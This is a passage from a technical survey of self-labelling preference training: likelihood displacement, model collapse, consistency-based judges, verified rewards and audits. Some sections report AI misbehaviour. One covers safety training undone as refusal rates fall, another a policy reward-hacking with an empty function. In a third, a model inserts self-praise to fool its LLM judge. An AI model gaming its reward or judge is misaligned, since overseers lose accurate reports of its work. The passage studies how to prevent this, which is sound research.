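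Training a model to prefer an answer can make that answer less likely, even with only one prompt and one-word answers. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

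The explanation involves the vector that represents each possible next token. A training step moves the model's hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose that these vectors have only one dimension, agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the representation towards agreement by $-1 - (-1.5) = 0.5$. If the token vectors stay fixed, the score of "Yes" rises by 0.5, while the scores of "No" and "Never" fall by 0.5 and 0.75. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but only "Yes" has a higher score than before.

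For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that estimates how much displacement a pair will cause:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's hidden representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score means the model's representations of the two answers are more similar. On UltraFeedback, the chosen answers lost more probability in groups of pairs with higher scores. Similar wording alone did not predict the loss.

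Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had models write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts. A separate judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and the training data preferred refusals to other answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one acceptable answer over a similar one. Training was meant to raise refusal rates, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

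A fixed external judge labelled all of these pairs, so using one doesn't prevent displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores did prevent it, and raised the refusal rate. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but refusals increased less. DPO on human-labelled answers from a variety of models caused no displacement.

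Pairs of similar answers did serious damage in these experiments, although Wang and colleagues expected them to have little effect on training. The two results are compatible, because answers can be similar enough to cause displacement without being so similar that the gradient vanishes. Displacement could get worse during a self-labelling loop if pairs become more alike with each round, but neither paper measured this.

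The type of judge matters more in the next round. Suppose displacement lowers a chosen answer's probability from 85% to 40% and raises an unintended answer's from 5% to 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen answer's implicit reward is −0.08 and the unintended answer's is +0.21. If the policy writes both answers, its implicit reward will label the unintended one as chosen. A competent outside judge would still prefer the original answer and could correct the mistake. The loss and the choice of pairs start the displacement, but labelling with the implicit reward can reinforce it.

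### When rare answers disappear

"Model collapse" usually refers to a failure that can happen without any preference labels, when each model learns to imitate data generated by the previous one. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) identifies sampling as the main cause. If a type of text has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts will contain none of it about 37% of the time. A model that copies that sample exactly will never produce the type again. Rare types tend to disappear first. In the simplest case, where each generation copies the frequencies in a finite sample, only one type eventually remains.

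Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later version on text generated by the one before it. Later versions predicted the original text less well and produced some passages that the first version would have been very unlikely to write. Performance degraded only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data.

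This experiment replaced most or all of the original data in every generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the old data and adding generated data to everything collected so far. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error on real test data rose over the generations when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

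Their proof for linear regression shows why. When data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, generation $i$ adds error in proportion to $1/i^2$, so the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ times the first generation's error.

In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with images of faces, the models still lost minor details such as glasses even when the original data stayed in the training set. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on accumulated data also ends up worse than one trained only on real data.

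Preference training differs from these experiments because a judge selects which generated answers to learn from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) add selection to the theory in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the model generates several candidates, someone picks one with a probability that depends on a fixed reward $r$, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. With a very large number of candidates, $t$ rounds have the same effect as RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$, so the model loses variety as it does in iterative DPO with a fixed reward and a moving reference model. The average reward rises more when the candidates' rewards vary more, and eventually only answers with the highest available reward remain.

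A fixed external judge therefore doesn't prevent the loss of variety here. Its selection removes the lower-scoring answers, including unusual ones that some people would want. It does at least determine which answers survive. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to people whose tastes drift towards whatever the model shows them. Any distinct item can then take over completely if both the model and its users start close enough to it. The paper describes users, but a judge that shares the policy's weights could create a similar dependence on the starting point.

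Mixing in reference data limits how much probability any answer can lose. If 20% of each round's training data comes from the original distribution and the model imitates the mixture exactly, every answer keeps at least 20% of its original probability. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward still ends up higher than in the reference data. Wei and colleagues prove that, with a large enough share of reference data, the model and its users approach the same stable state wherever they start. A small share may not be enough if the selection is malicious. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data failed to counteract such selection.

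This protection does not carry over directly to DPO, because it depends on training the model to imitate its data. DPO only adjusts the gap between two answers, so replaying old preference pairs doesn't guarantee any answer a minimum probability. DICE replayed such pairs in every round, and Zephyr still got worse in the third round.

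## Can a model's consistency with itself replace an outside judge?

Several teams have tried to make self-labelling more reliable without an outside judge, mainly by comparing two judgements from the same model and trusting a label less when the two disagree.

There is a good argument that consistency can replace an outside judge, but it depends on mistakes being independent. Suppose two judges each rank 70% of pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. Discarding the other pairs gives much cleaner labels without an outside judge. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality because the filter only removes noise and adds no information about what people prefer.

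### Softening the labels with CREAM

Wang and colleagues designed CREAM for pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality, where hard labels are overconfident. Separate reward models would probably differ in how they rank such a pair. A self-labelling loop has no separate models, so CREAM uses the previous version of the policy for comparison.

In each round, the current policy writes five answers to every prompt. CREAM ranks them by the current model's implicit reward, then ranks the same answers by the previous model's. It compares the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Rescaling this to $(\tau+1)/2$ gives the share of pairs on which the models agree. The average over all prompts, $c$, is the agreement rate for the round. (In the first round, the previous model is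 also the reference model, so its implicit reward is zero for every answer. CREAM ranks by its log-probability instead.)

Suppose the current model ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E, and the previous model ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The two rankings differ on two of the ten pairs, A with B and D with E, so tau is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$ and the agreement is 0.8. If the only other prompt has an agreement of 0.6, then $c = 0.7$.

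CREAM then takes the current model's top and bottom answers as the chosen and rejected ones and trains on both possible labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-c)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

This loss is lowest when the gap between the two implicit rewards is $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, or 0.85 in the example. CREAM therefore gives the gap a finite target, which hard labels do not.

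The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks after two rounds, in percent.

| Model | After fine-tuning | Plain loop | CREAM | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 80.24 | 80.71 | 83.37 | 82.12 |
| Llama-2 | 49.35 | 40.08 | 50.51 | 59.35 |
| Llama-2 13B | 55.41 | 49.33 | 57.46 | – |
| Llama-3 without instruction training | 34.52 | 35.55 | 42.67 | – |

With CREAM, Llama-3 peaked at 83.65% after three rounds and was still at 82.73% after five, when the plain loop had fallen to 68.59%. After two rounds, the CREAM run scored higher than the run with the outside judge, which had access to the correct answers. This is the best evidence that a model's consistency can replace an outside judge. On Llama-2, however, CREAM did little more than prevent the decline, while the outside judge added ten points.

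With a prompted self-judge, Llama-3's average after two rounds was 80.59% using CREAM, compared with 77.17% using the plain loop. This gain was slightly larger than CREAM's gain with the implicit reward, but it only brought the model back to about its starting average.

### What the agreement rate contributes

CREAM applies the same agreement rate to every pair in a round, so it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. In the example, both models prefer A to E, but that label still gets a weight of only 0.7. Wang and colleagues also tried using each prompt's own agreement rate, which should work better if disagreement is a sign of bad labels. After two rounds, this gave 82.24%, compared with 83.37% for the shared rate. They attribute the drop to noise, since five answers give a rough estimate for a single prompt.

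The benefit therefore comes from trusting all the labels less. Smaller steps alone don't explain it, because multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25 or 0.5 gave only 81.32% and 81.10%. A hand-picked agreement rate did no better, at 81.29%. This is puzzling because the measured rate is also a single number per round, and the search included values close to most of the measured ones. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of CREAM's lead.

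It is also unclear how CREAM worked in its first round. Wang and colleagues give the agreement between the first two trained versions as 0.73 in one table and 0.39 in another. They call 0.39 acceptable, but any rate below 0.5 gives the reversed label more weight, so training would favour the answer the model ranked last. Llama-3 still improved by 1.5 points in that round.

### Two judges inside one model

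Zhou and colleagues compared Mistral-7B's implicit reward with its prompted judgements in an ordinary self-labelling loop. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, both on new data and on data from the previous round.

The prompted judge could account for the disagreement by itself, so the disagreement doesn't show that both judges were bad. The prompted judge was only about 50% accurate on RewardBench, and a judge that guesses at random disagrees with any other judge half the time, however accurate the other one is. Filtering by agreement with a judge like that would discard half the data without making the rest more accurate.

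Zhou and colleagues' method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), therefore trains the judges as well as filtering the pairs. For each pair of answers, it calculates each judge's probability that one answer is better. When one judge is more than 70% confident, the loss penalises the other for disagreeing with it. A further term rewards confidence, since otherwise both judges could agree by assigning 50% to every pair. DPO trains only on pairs where both judges currently prefer the same answer. Both judges update at every training step, so a pair can enter or leave the training data during a round.

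Suppose the implicit reward gives answer A an 80% chance of being better and the prompted judge gives it 40%. DPO skips the pair, but the loss pulls the prompted judge towards 80%. Once the judge's probability passes 50%, DPO starts training the policy to prefer A.

SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.8% to 24.9% in three rounds. Under the same conditions, the model reached 14.2% with labels from its implicit reward alone and 15.9% with labels from the outside judge, Skywork-Reward. SCIR raised Mistral-7B-Instruct from 22.1% to 35.0%, with almost all of the gain in the first two rounds. With an ordinary prompted self-judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct finished at 24.0%.

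These large gains were limited to chat. Mistral-7B's accuracy stayed at about 36% on GSM8K and 60% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the low learning rate and to training data that was mostly unrelated to either test.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from consistency. Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round with one component removed at a time. The full method reached 24.9%, compared with 22.7% without the disagreement penalty and 22.4% without the filter. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neither difference is conclusive. All these runs also started from a model already trained with two rounds of full SCIR, which could hide some of the effect.

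Tests on RewardBench give more direct evidence that agreement is informative. Pairs on which the two judges agreed had more accurate labels than either judge produced alone. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of these labels rose over the rounds with SCIR but gradually fell in the ordinary loop.

*ConsistRM* (2026) trained judges built on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by rewarding consistency in both their verdicts and their written critiques. The method gave the best results in the paper's comparison without any human-annotated training data. Consistency can evidently improve a judge, at least when the starting model is fairly capable.

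### Answers from older and newer models

Temporal Self-Rewarding, by Wang and colleagues at Peking University, changes where the answers come from instead of comparing judgements. It takes many of the rejected answers from the initial model and many of the chosen ones from a temporary, more heavily trained model.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, for runs that used about the same amount of computing.

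| Model | Start | Ordinary loop, 4 rounds | Temporal loop, 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.73 | 19.92 | 27.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.96 | 35.57 | 38.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.45 | 21.53 | 34.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 | 25.48 | 30.58 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with the temporal loop also ended slightly ahead on tests outside chat. It answered 56.3% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 55.0%, and solved 26.2% of programming problems, compared with 23.8%.

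The made-up example with a good, a padded and a wrong answer suggests why older answers help. The judge recognises wrong answers but prefers padding. When the policy gives a wrong answer only 2% of the time, 87% of seven-sample batches contain no wrong answer, so the judge can only compare good answers with padded ones. If the original model gives a wrong answer 20% of the time, only 21% of its seven-sample batches contain none. Sampling from the original model therefore gives the judge more of the comparisons it gets right.

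But the judge would still label the padded answer as chosen. The method assumes that newer answers are better than older ones and has no way to check this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method stops working if ordinary self-rewarding brings no improvement. The results for the smallest model fit this, since neither loop improved it much.

### Errors that both judges share

The two judges with 70% accuracy might instead share a bias that makes both wrong on the same 20% of pairs. If each also makes independent mistakes on 12.5% of the other pairs, each is still 70% accurate overall. They then agree on 82.5% of pairs, but their shared verdict is right on only 74% of those, compared with 84% when all their mistakes are independent.

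The errors that remain are also more harmful. About 94% of them come from the shared bias, which now affects 24% of the training pairs, up from 20% before filtering. The filter removed random mistakes, which would largely have cancelled out, and kept those that push the policy in the same direction.

In the idealised loop with the padded answer, every version of the implicit reward ranks the answers the same way. CREAM would therefore treat every label as certain from the second round onward, and the policy would keep learning to pad its answers.

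Real judges can share errors for a simpler reason. Wang and colleagues point out that successive models tend to behave alike because each one learns from the previous one's labels. In the later rounds of CREAM, agreement between versions was 81% to 92%. If two versions each rank 70% of pairs correctly and agree on 92%, both are wrong on 26% of pairs, so only 4 of each version's 30 percentage points of error show up as disagreement. Training on a model's labels doesn't always produce this much agreement. In the plain loop, successive versions agreed on fewer than half of all pairs.

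SCIR's two judges work differently, which should make their errors less alike. Even so, internal judges tend to favour long answers, so Zhou and colleagues added a length penalty. Agreement between the judges would not have exposed that preference. SCIR also trains the judges to agree, so one can pick up the other's confident mistakes, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right.

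A study of language models as judges gives an idea of how far errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two Qwen judges that differed only in their random seed. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of $n$ is worth from the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors:

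$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

By this formula, two judges with a correlation of 0.38 count as about 1.45 independent ones. Two successive versions of a policy may count as fewer, because the later one starts from the earlier one's weights and trains on its labels.

An outside judge isn't necessarily independent either. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. All three were more than 90% accurate on RewardBench, but together they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the nine judges were all wrong together on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

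### Checking CREAM against an outside judge

Wang and colleagues ran a test that helps show how much CREAM loses by relying on the previous model. For one round, they measured the policy's agreement with the outside judge instead. The policy's own implicit reward still decided which answer in each pair was better, so the outside judge affected only how much weight those labels got in training.

The choice between the outside judge and the previous model made almost no difference for Llama-3, which averaged 81.6% with the judge and 81.7% with the previous model. Llama-2 averaged 50.2% with the judge and 48.8% with the previous model, slightly below its starting point of 49.4%. These results suggest that the judge helped Llama-2, but the evidence isn't firm because each average has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The benefit was also uneven, with a gain on elementary science questions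 and a loss on GSM8K.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Llama-3 is consistent enough to act as its own check because it is better aligned to begin with. For Llama-2, using an outside measure of reliability to adjust trust in the labels added about 1.3 points in the first round, whereas having the outside judge choose the labels added about ten. This gap shows the limits of adjusting trust, since even a perfect estimate of how often a judge is wrong doesn't provide the right answers.

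### More consistent but no more accurate

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether a more consistent model also judges better. They used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-4 4B to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels, and prompted the model to judge its own arguments. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Because the judge was the model being trained, it changed at every step.

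The trained model became much more consistent on new dilemmas. Reversing the order of the options changed its choice in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3% before training. But it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, a statistically significant drop.

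The self-judge seems to have rewarded a decisive style. Of the features that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked, words such as "must" and "should" were most strongly linked with reward, and the model used them much more after training. Comparing the arguments in both orders removed the effect of position, but not a preference for decisive language that was the same in either order.

Even without training, adding four arbitrary examples to the prompt also made the model more consistent. It cut the share of order-dependent choices to 4.3%, a lower share than training achieved, but the model sided with the narrator slightly more often than before. A model can therefore become more consistent without its judgement improving.

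### When internal checks are enough

An internal check works best when the judge already labels most of the important pairs correctly and its mistakes vary between versions or prompts. CREAM on Llama-3 seems to have met these conditions for five rounds.

The agreement rate can't show whether the conditions hold, because it is high both when two judges share knowledge and when they share a mistake. Disagreement is more useful because, unless the answers are equally good, it means at least one judge is wrong, and a pipeline can then give the label less weight. Agreement gives no warning when every version of the model favors padding or holds the same false belief. Detecting these shared errors requires some answers whose quality is known from another source.

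## What outside information prevents each failure?

Outside information can range from an answer key for every training problem to a single decision about when to stop training. Answer keys are expensive and don't exist for most chatbot requests, so developers have good reason to look for the least outside information that prevents a given failure. Many training pipelines already use more outside information than their descriptions suggest.

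### Hidden anchors

DICE uses no outside labels for its new answers, but its prompts, starting model and first-round judge all depend on UltraFeedback. Chen and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 scores to choose $\beta$ and the share of replayed pairs. Their main results stop after two rounds, and they report the third round's decline in an appendix.

Choosing settings this way gives the model very little information in the information-theoretic sense. Chen and colleagues tried two values of $\beta$ and five replay shares for Zephyr. A developer who also used the benchmark to decide which of three rounds to stop at would have 30 combinations to choose from. Picking one conveys at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits, about as much as five preference labels.

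Those few bits can still matter a lot, because each benchmark score summarises 805 outside judgements of the finished policy. For instance, stopping after the second round avoided the third-round losses of almost seven points.

Tuning on a benchmark also tends to inflate the score on it. Chen and colleagues checked for this by choosing the replay share on AlpacaEval 2 and testing it on Arena-Hard, then doing the reverse. The same share was best, or tied for best, both ways. However, this check would not reveal a preference that both benchmarks' judges share.

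### Replaying the original preferences

DICE's most visible source of outside information is the UltraFeedback pairs it replays. The table shows how the two models' win rates changed with the share of replayed pairs, in percent.

| Replayed share | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
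| 10% | – | – | 27.55 | 39.1 |
| 25% | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
| 75% | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| 100% | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

Replay contributed little to the gains. With the best replay share, Zephyr gained 8.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and Llama-3 gained 9.4. Without replay, they gained 6.2 and 8.7. These differences are small given that each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The figures seem to come from the better of two rounds. After one round, Zephyr scored 18.88% without replay and 19.03% with a replay share of one half, so any benefit must have come in the second round.

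Llama-3 clearly did worse when replayed pairs made up a large share of its training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes better answers and needs less old data.

The idealised loop shows what replay can and can't do. Suppose that a share $\gamma$ of the labels on a pair of answers comes from the original data, where the reward gap is $g^*$, and the rest come from the implicit reward, where the gap is $g_t$. With soft labels, moving references and small gaps, the next implicit reward has a gap of

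$$g_{t+1} \approx (1-\gamma)\,g_t + \gamma\,g^*$$

Any departure from the original labels is therefore multiplied by $1-\gamma$ each round, where $\gamma$ is the replay fraction. After three rounds, an eighth of the departure remains with half replay, and 73% remains with one-tenth replay.

If the judge still reproduces the original labels, $g_t$ equals $g^*$ and replay has no effect. The policy keeps moving by the same amount every round, including towards any mistakes in the original data. In the example with the padded answer, the original labels favoured padding, so replaying them would teach the policy to pad more.

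In practice, replay is even weaker, because the old pairs contain different answers from those the policy now writes. Training on the old pairs can correct the new answers only through the parameters that both share. Chen and colleagues published no third round without replay, so it is unknown whether replay reduced the decline.

### Updating an implicit reward on verified answers

A program that checks answers can grade the policy's current outputs. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a program to keep an implicit reward accurate during training. Its method, PRIME, makes three copies of a fine-tuned model. One is the policy, one supplies the numerator of the implicit reward, and one stays fixed as the reference model.

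At each step, the policy writes several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the code on test cases. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy, then updates the implicit reward $\hat r$ on the remaining solutions with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,v \log \sigma\big(\hat r(y)\big) - (1-v)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat r(y))\big)$$

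where $v$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The slope of this loss with respect to the reward is $\sigma(\hat r) - v$, the difference between what the reward predicted and what the program found.

Suppose a solution has an implicit reward of 1, which means the model gives it a 73% chance of being correct. If it is wrong, the slope is 0.73 and the update lowers the reward a lot. If it is correct, the slope is −0.27 and the update raises the reward a little. The program's verdicts are useful exactly where they differ from the model's predictions. If the loop supplied its own soft labels, it would set $v$ equal to $\sigma(\hat r)$, and the slope would always be zero.

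An answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, so PRIME can also reward individual tokens, even though the program checks only the result. PRIME then trains the policy on both the token rewards and the outcome of the program's check.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then averaged 28.8% accuracy on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. After 240 steps of reinforcement learning, the average rose to 36.9% with the program's correctness checks as the only reward, and to 41.0% with PRIME. PRIME reached 43.9% after 592 steps. Verified answers alone, without any implicit reward, were therefore enough to produce most of the improvement seen in the first 240 steps.

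Cui and colleagues credit much of PRIME's success to updating the reward during training. PRIME differs from DICE because the policy and the model inside the reward diverge after the first step, and the reward's only information about correctness comes from the verdicts.

PRIME also needs tasks with a checkable result, which most conversation lacks. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as suitable only for outcomes that are either right or wrong. That is slightly too strict, because Cui and colleagues scored code by the share of tests it passed.

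### Verifying only some of the answers

A pipeline may not need an answer key for every problem. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) trained two small models, with 125 and 350 million parameters, to solve school mathematics problems by writing short programs. For about 385,000 problems without trusted answers, a larger model acted as a judge and supplied the reward. One judge, Qwen3-8B, had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a program was correct, and its probability of "Yes" determined the reward. The other was a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to recognise correct solutions.

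On the SVAMP benchmark, three of the four runs that relied on a single judge collapsed. In one example of reward hacking, the policy submitted an empty function and received a good score. When Shen and colleagues added verified rewards on SVAMP's 3,043 training problems, all six runs remained stable and reached accuracies of 41.8% to 47.0%, compared with 40.1% and 41.4% for verified rewards alone.

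The verified problems made up less than 1% of the total but carried half the weight in the training loss. A 600-million-parameter model did best on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination with a weight of only 10%. It scored 16.7%, compared with 11.3% at a weight of 50% and 15.4% at 90%. The scores don't consistently rise or fall with the weight, probably because the examination has just 30 problems. The model also scored 15.5% without any verified rewards, so this experiment doesn't show how much verification is needed to prevent collapse.

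Shen and colleagues report that partial verification also failed at times, with hacking continuing on the unverified problems while the verified ones gave sensible rewards. In one setting they gave no reward to programs shorter than four lines, but such patches occasionally gave every answer zero reward and themselves caused a collapse.

The judges in these experiments were fixed and separate from the policy. A prompted self-judge with the same blind spots would share at least their tendency to reward empty answers, but nobody tested one. Gadetsky and colleagues describe the same remedy for judges that score each step of a solution. Earlier researchers using such judges mixed in verified rewards on part of the data to prevent reward hacking.

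### Checking the questions

In some training loops, the model writes the problems as well as the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied one in which Qwen3-4B-Base both proposed short Python programs and predicted what they would print. Outside information could enter this loop in two places. A gate could admit a program to the training data only if it ran and printed the same output twice. Independently of the gate, the reward for a prediction could depend either on the interpreter's actual output or on how many of the model's 16 attempts agreed.

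The proposer received more reward when the solver failed. Failure was judged against the interpreter's output in some runs and against the proposer's own stated answer in others. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language of integer expressions, where every valid expression has exactly one result. The starting model was about 14% accurate in Python and 53% accurate in the tiny language.

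| Gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 61% |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own answer | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own answer | Interpreter | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own answer | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

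With the gate on, the model learned Python almost as well from agreement among its own answers as from the true outputs. Even the true outputs didn't help when the gate was off, because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering. The solver fails on such programs however well it reasons, since the interpreter's answer is effectively random.

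The tiny language has no such programs, and there the runs with true outputs stayed near their starting level without the gate. Only the runs that rewarded agreement fell. An answer key is therefore enough when the questions have stable answers, and Pu and colleagues' statement that no reward suffices without the gate applies to the Python task. (The test in the tiny language had 150 items, so the gains of 7 to 10 points with the gate are less certain than the losses without it.)

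Better information in one part of the loop could do harm. In Python without the gate, the agreement-based solver collapsed faster when the proposer used the interpreter. Pu and colleagues think this happened because the proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to agree on a wrong answer. But in the tiny language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended at 38% and the other at 18%, so the effect may not be general.

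A gate of this kind screens questions but gives no information about which answer is right, so it isn't strictly an external anchor. It also isn't enough in every loop. The 17,000 mathematics problems that He and colleagues used all had definite answers, and training on majority votes still collapsed.

### How strict a check has to be

Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the rejected programs through the gate, in runs where both rewards came from the model itself. When none got through, the agreement reward exceeded true accuracy on the training problems by 0.16. When 5% got through, the gap was 0.44, but test accuracy was only slightly lower (66.8% versus 67.4%). Test accuracy was 65.1% when 20% got through and 0.4% when 40% did.

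The collapse did not show in the model's average score on a broader set of tests. At 40% leakage, that average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level of 31.3%, so a developer watching only the average would have seen no reason to stop.

The share of invalid programs in the training data can be much higher than the leakage rate. If half of the proposed programs are valid, admitting 5% of the invalid ones makes about 5% of the admitted data invalid. If only a tenth are valid, the same leakage rate makes 31% of it invalid. The loop can make this worse by itself, since admitted invalid programs influence what the proposer writes next.

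Loosening the gate partway through training didn't help. After 150 steps with a strict gate, Pu and colleagues continued one run with 5% leakage. By step 500 its accuracy was 48.1%, versus 68.6% for the run that stayed strict. Oddly, 48.1% is much worse than the result of leaking 5% from the start, so chance differences between runs may be large.

The strict check eventually stalled learning, as fewer than 1% of the proposed programs entered the training data. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems instead of relaxing the check.

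Checks can be much less accurate when the problems are fixed. Suppose that a checker accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, and that the policy is correct with probability $p$. The average update to the log-odds of the correct answer is then proportional to

$$p(1-p)(a-b)$$

A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers ($a = 0.9$) and 30% of wrong ones ($b = 0.3$) slows learning by 40% but still pushes it in the right direction. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Rad and colleagues that training goes wrong only when $a-b$ falls below zero. With 40% leakage, the corresponding difference for the gate was still 0.6, yet the loop collapsed. The proof doesn't cover a model that keeps writing new problems in response to its own mistakes.

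### Fresh judgements and audits

No program can check whether an explanation is clear or an apology sounds sincere, so open-ended tasks need judgements from people or from other models. When Wolf and colleagues retrained a judge on 1,000 newly labelled prompts per round, over-optimisation became less severe but did not disappear.

A reward model can also learn from too few examples. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts by an agent.

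As training against that model continued, the reward it assigned kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* attributes this to the small number of attempts.

Deciding when to stop training takes fewer judgements than labelling the training data. After each round, outside judges can compare the new policy's answers with the previous policy's. A developer needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 50% to 45% at the 5% significance level, and about 200 to detect a fall to 40%. DICE trained on 9,600 pairs per round, so 780 judgements is about a twelfth of the number needed to label them all.

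An audit of this size protects the best policy so far but doesn't correct the labels that caused the decline. It can also miss rare failures. If the policy gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 500, a random sample of 200 prompts contains no such case 67% of the time. Auditors who know which failure they are looking for can choose prompts that make it more likely.

Freezing the judge requires no further outside judgements. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a frozen copy of the initial policy compares pairs of answers on one written criterion at a time. Training adds new criteria gradually and gives the latest one half of the weight. As with any fixed judge, the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's original errors.

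### How developers combine judges and checks

Several recent systems use a model's judgement to refine an outside check. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that answers questions about audio also compares its own lines of reasoning. The reward for each line of reasoning is its verified result plus $\alpha$ times the share of comparisons it wins. If a correct result counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and $\alpha$ is below 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, so the model's judgement can only change the order among answers with the same result.

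Models can also write their own grading criteria, but training may then reward them for writing easy ones. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) therefore rewards an answer for meeting both the model's criteria and a "golden" set from an outside dataset.

Alibaba's Qwen Team faced a similar problem in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), where a model learns to predict how software will respond to an agent's actions. A language model judge scores each prediction for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency. The model being trained learned to insert praise for itself, such as a statement that an operation had completed with every field correct. The team responded by hiding that model's reasoning from the judge, telling the judge to require exact matches where only one output is possible, and mixing the judge's scores with verdicts from checking programs at a ratio of nine to one.

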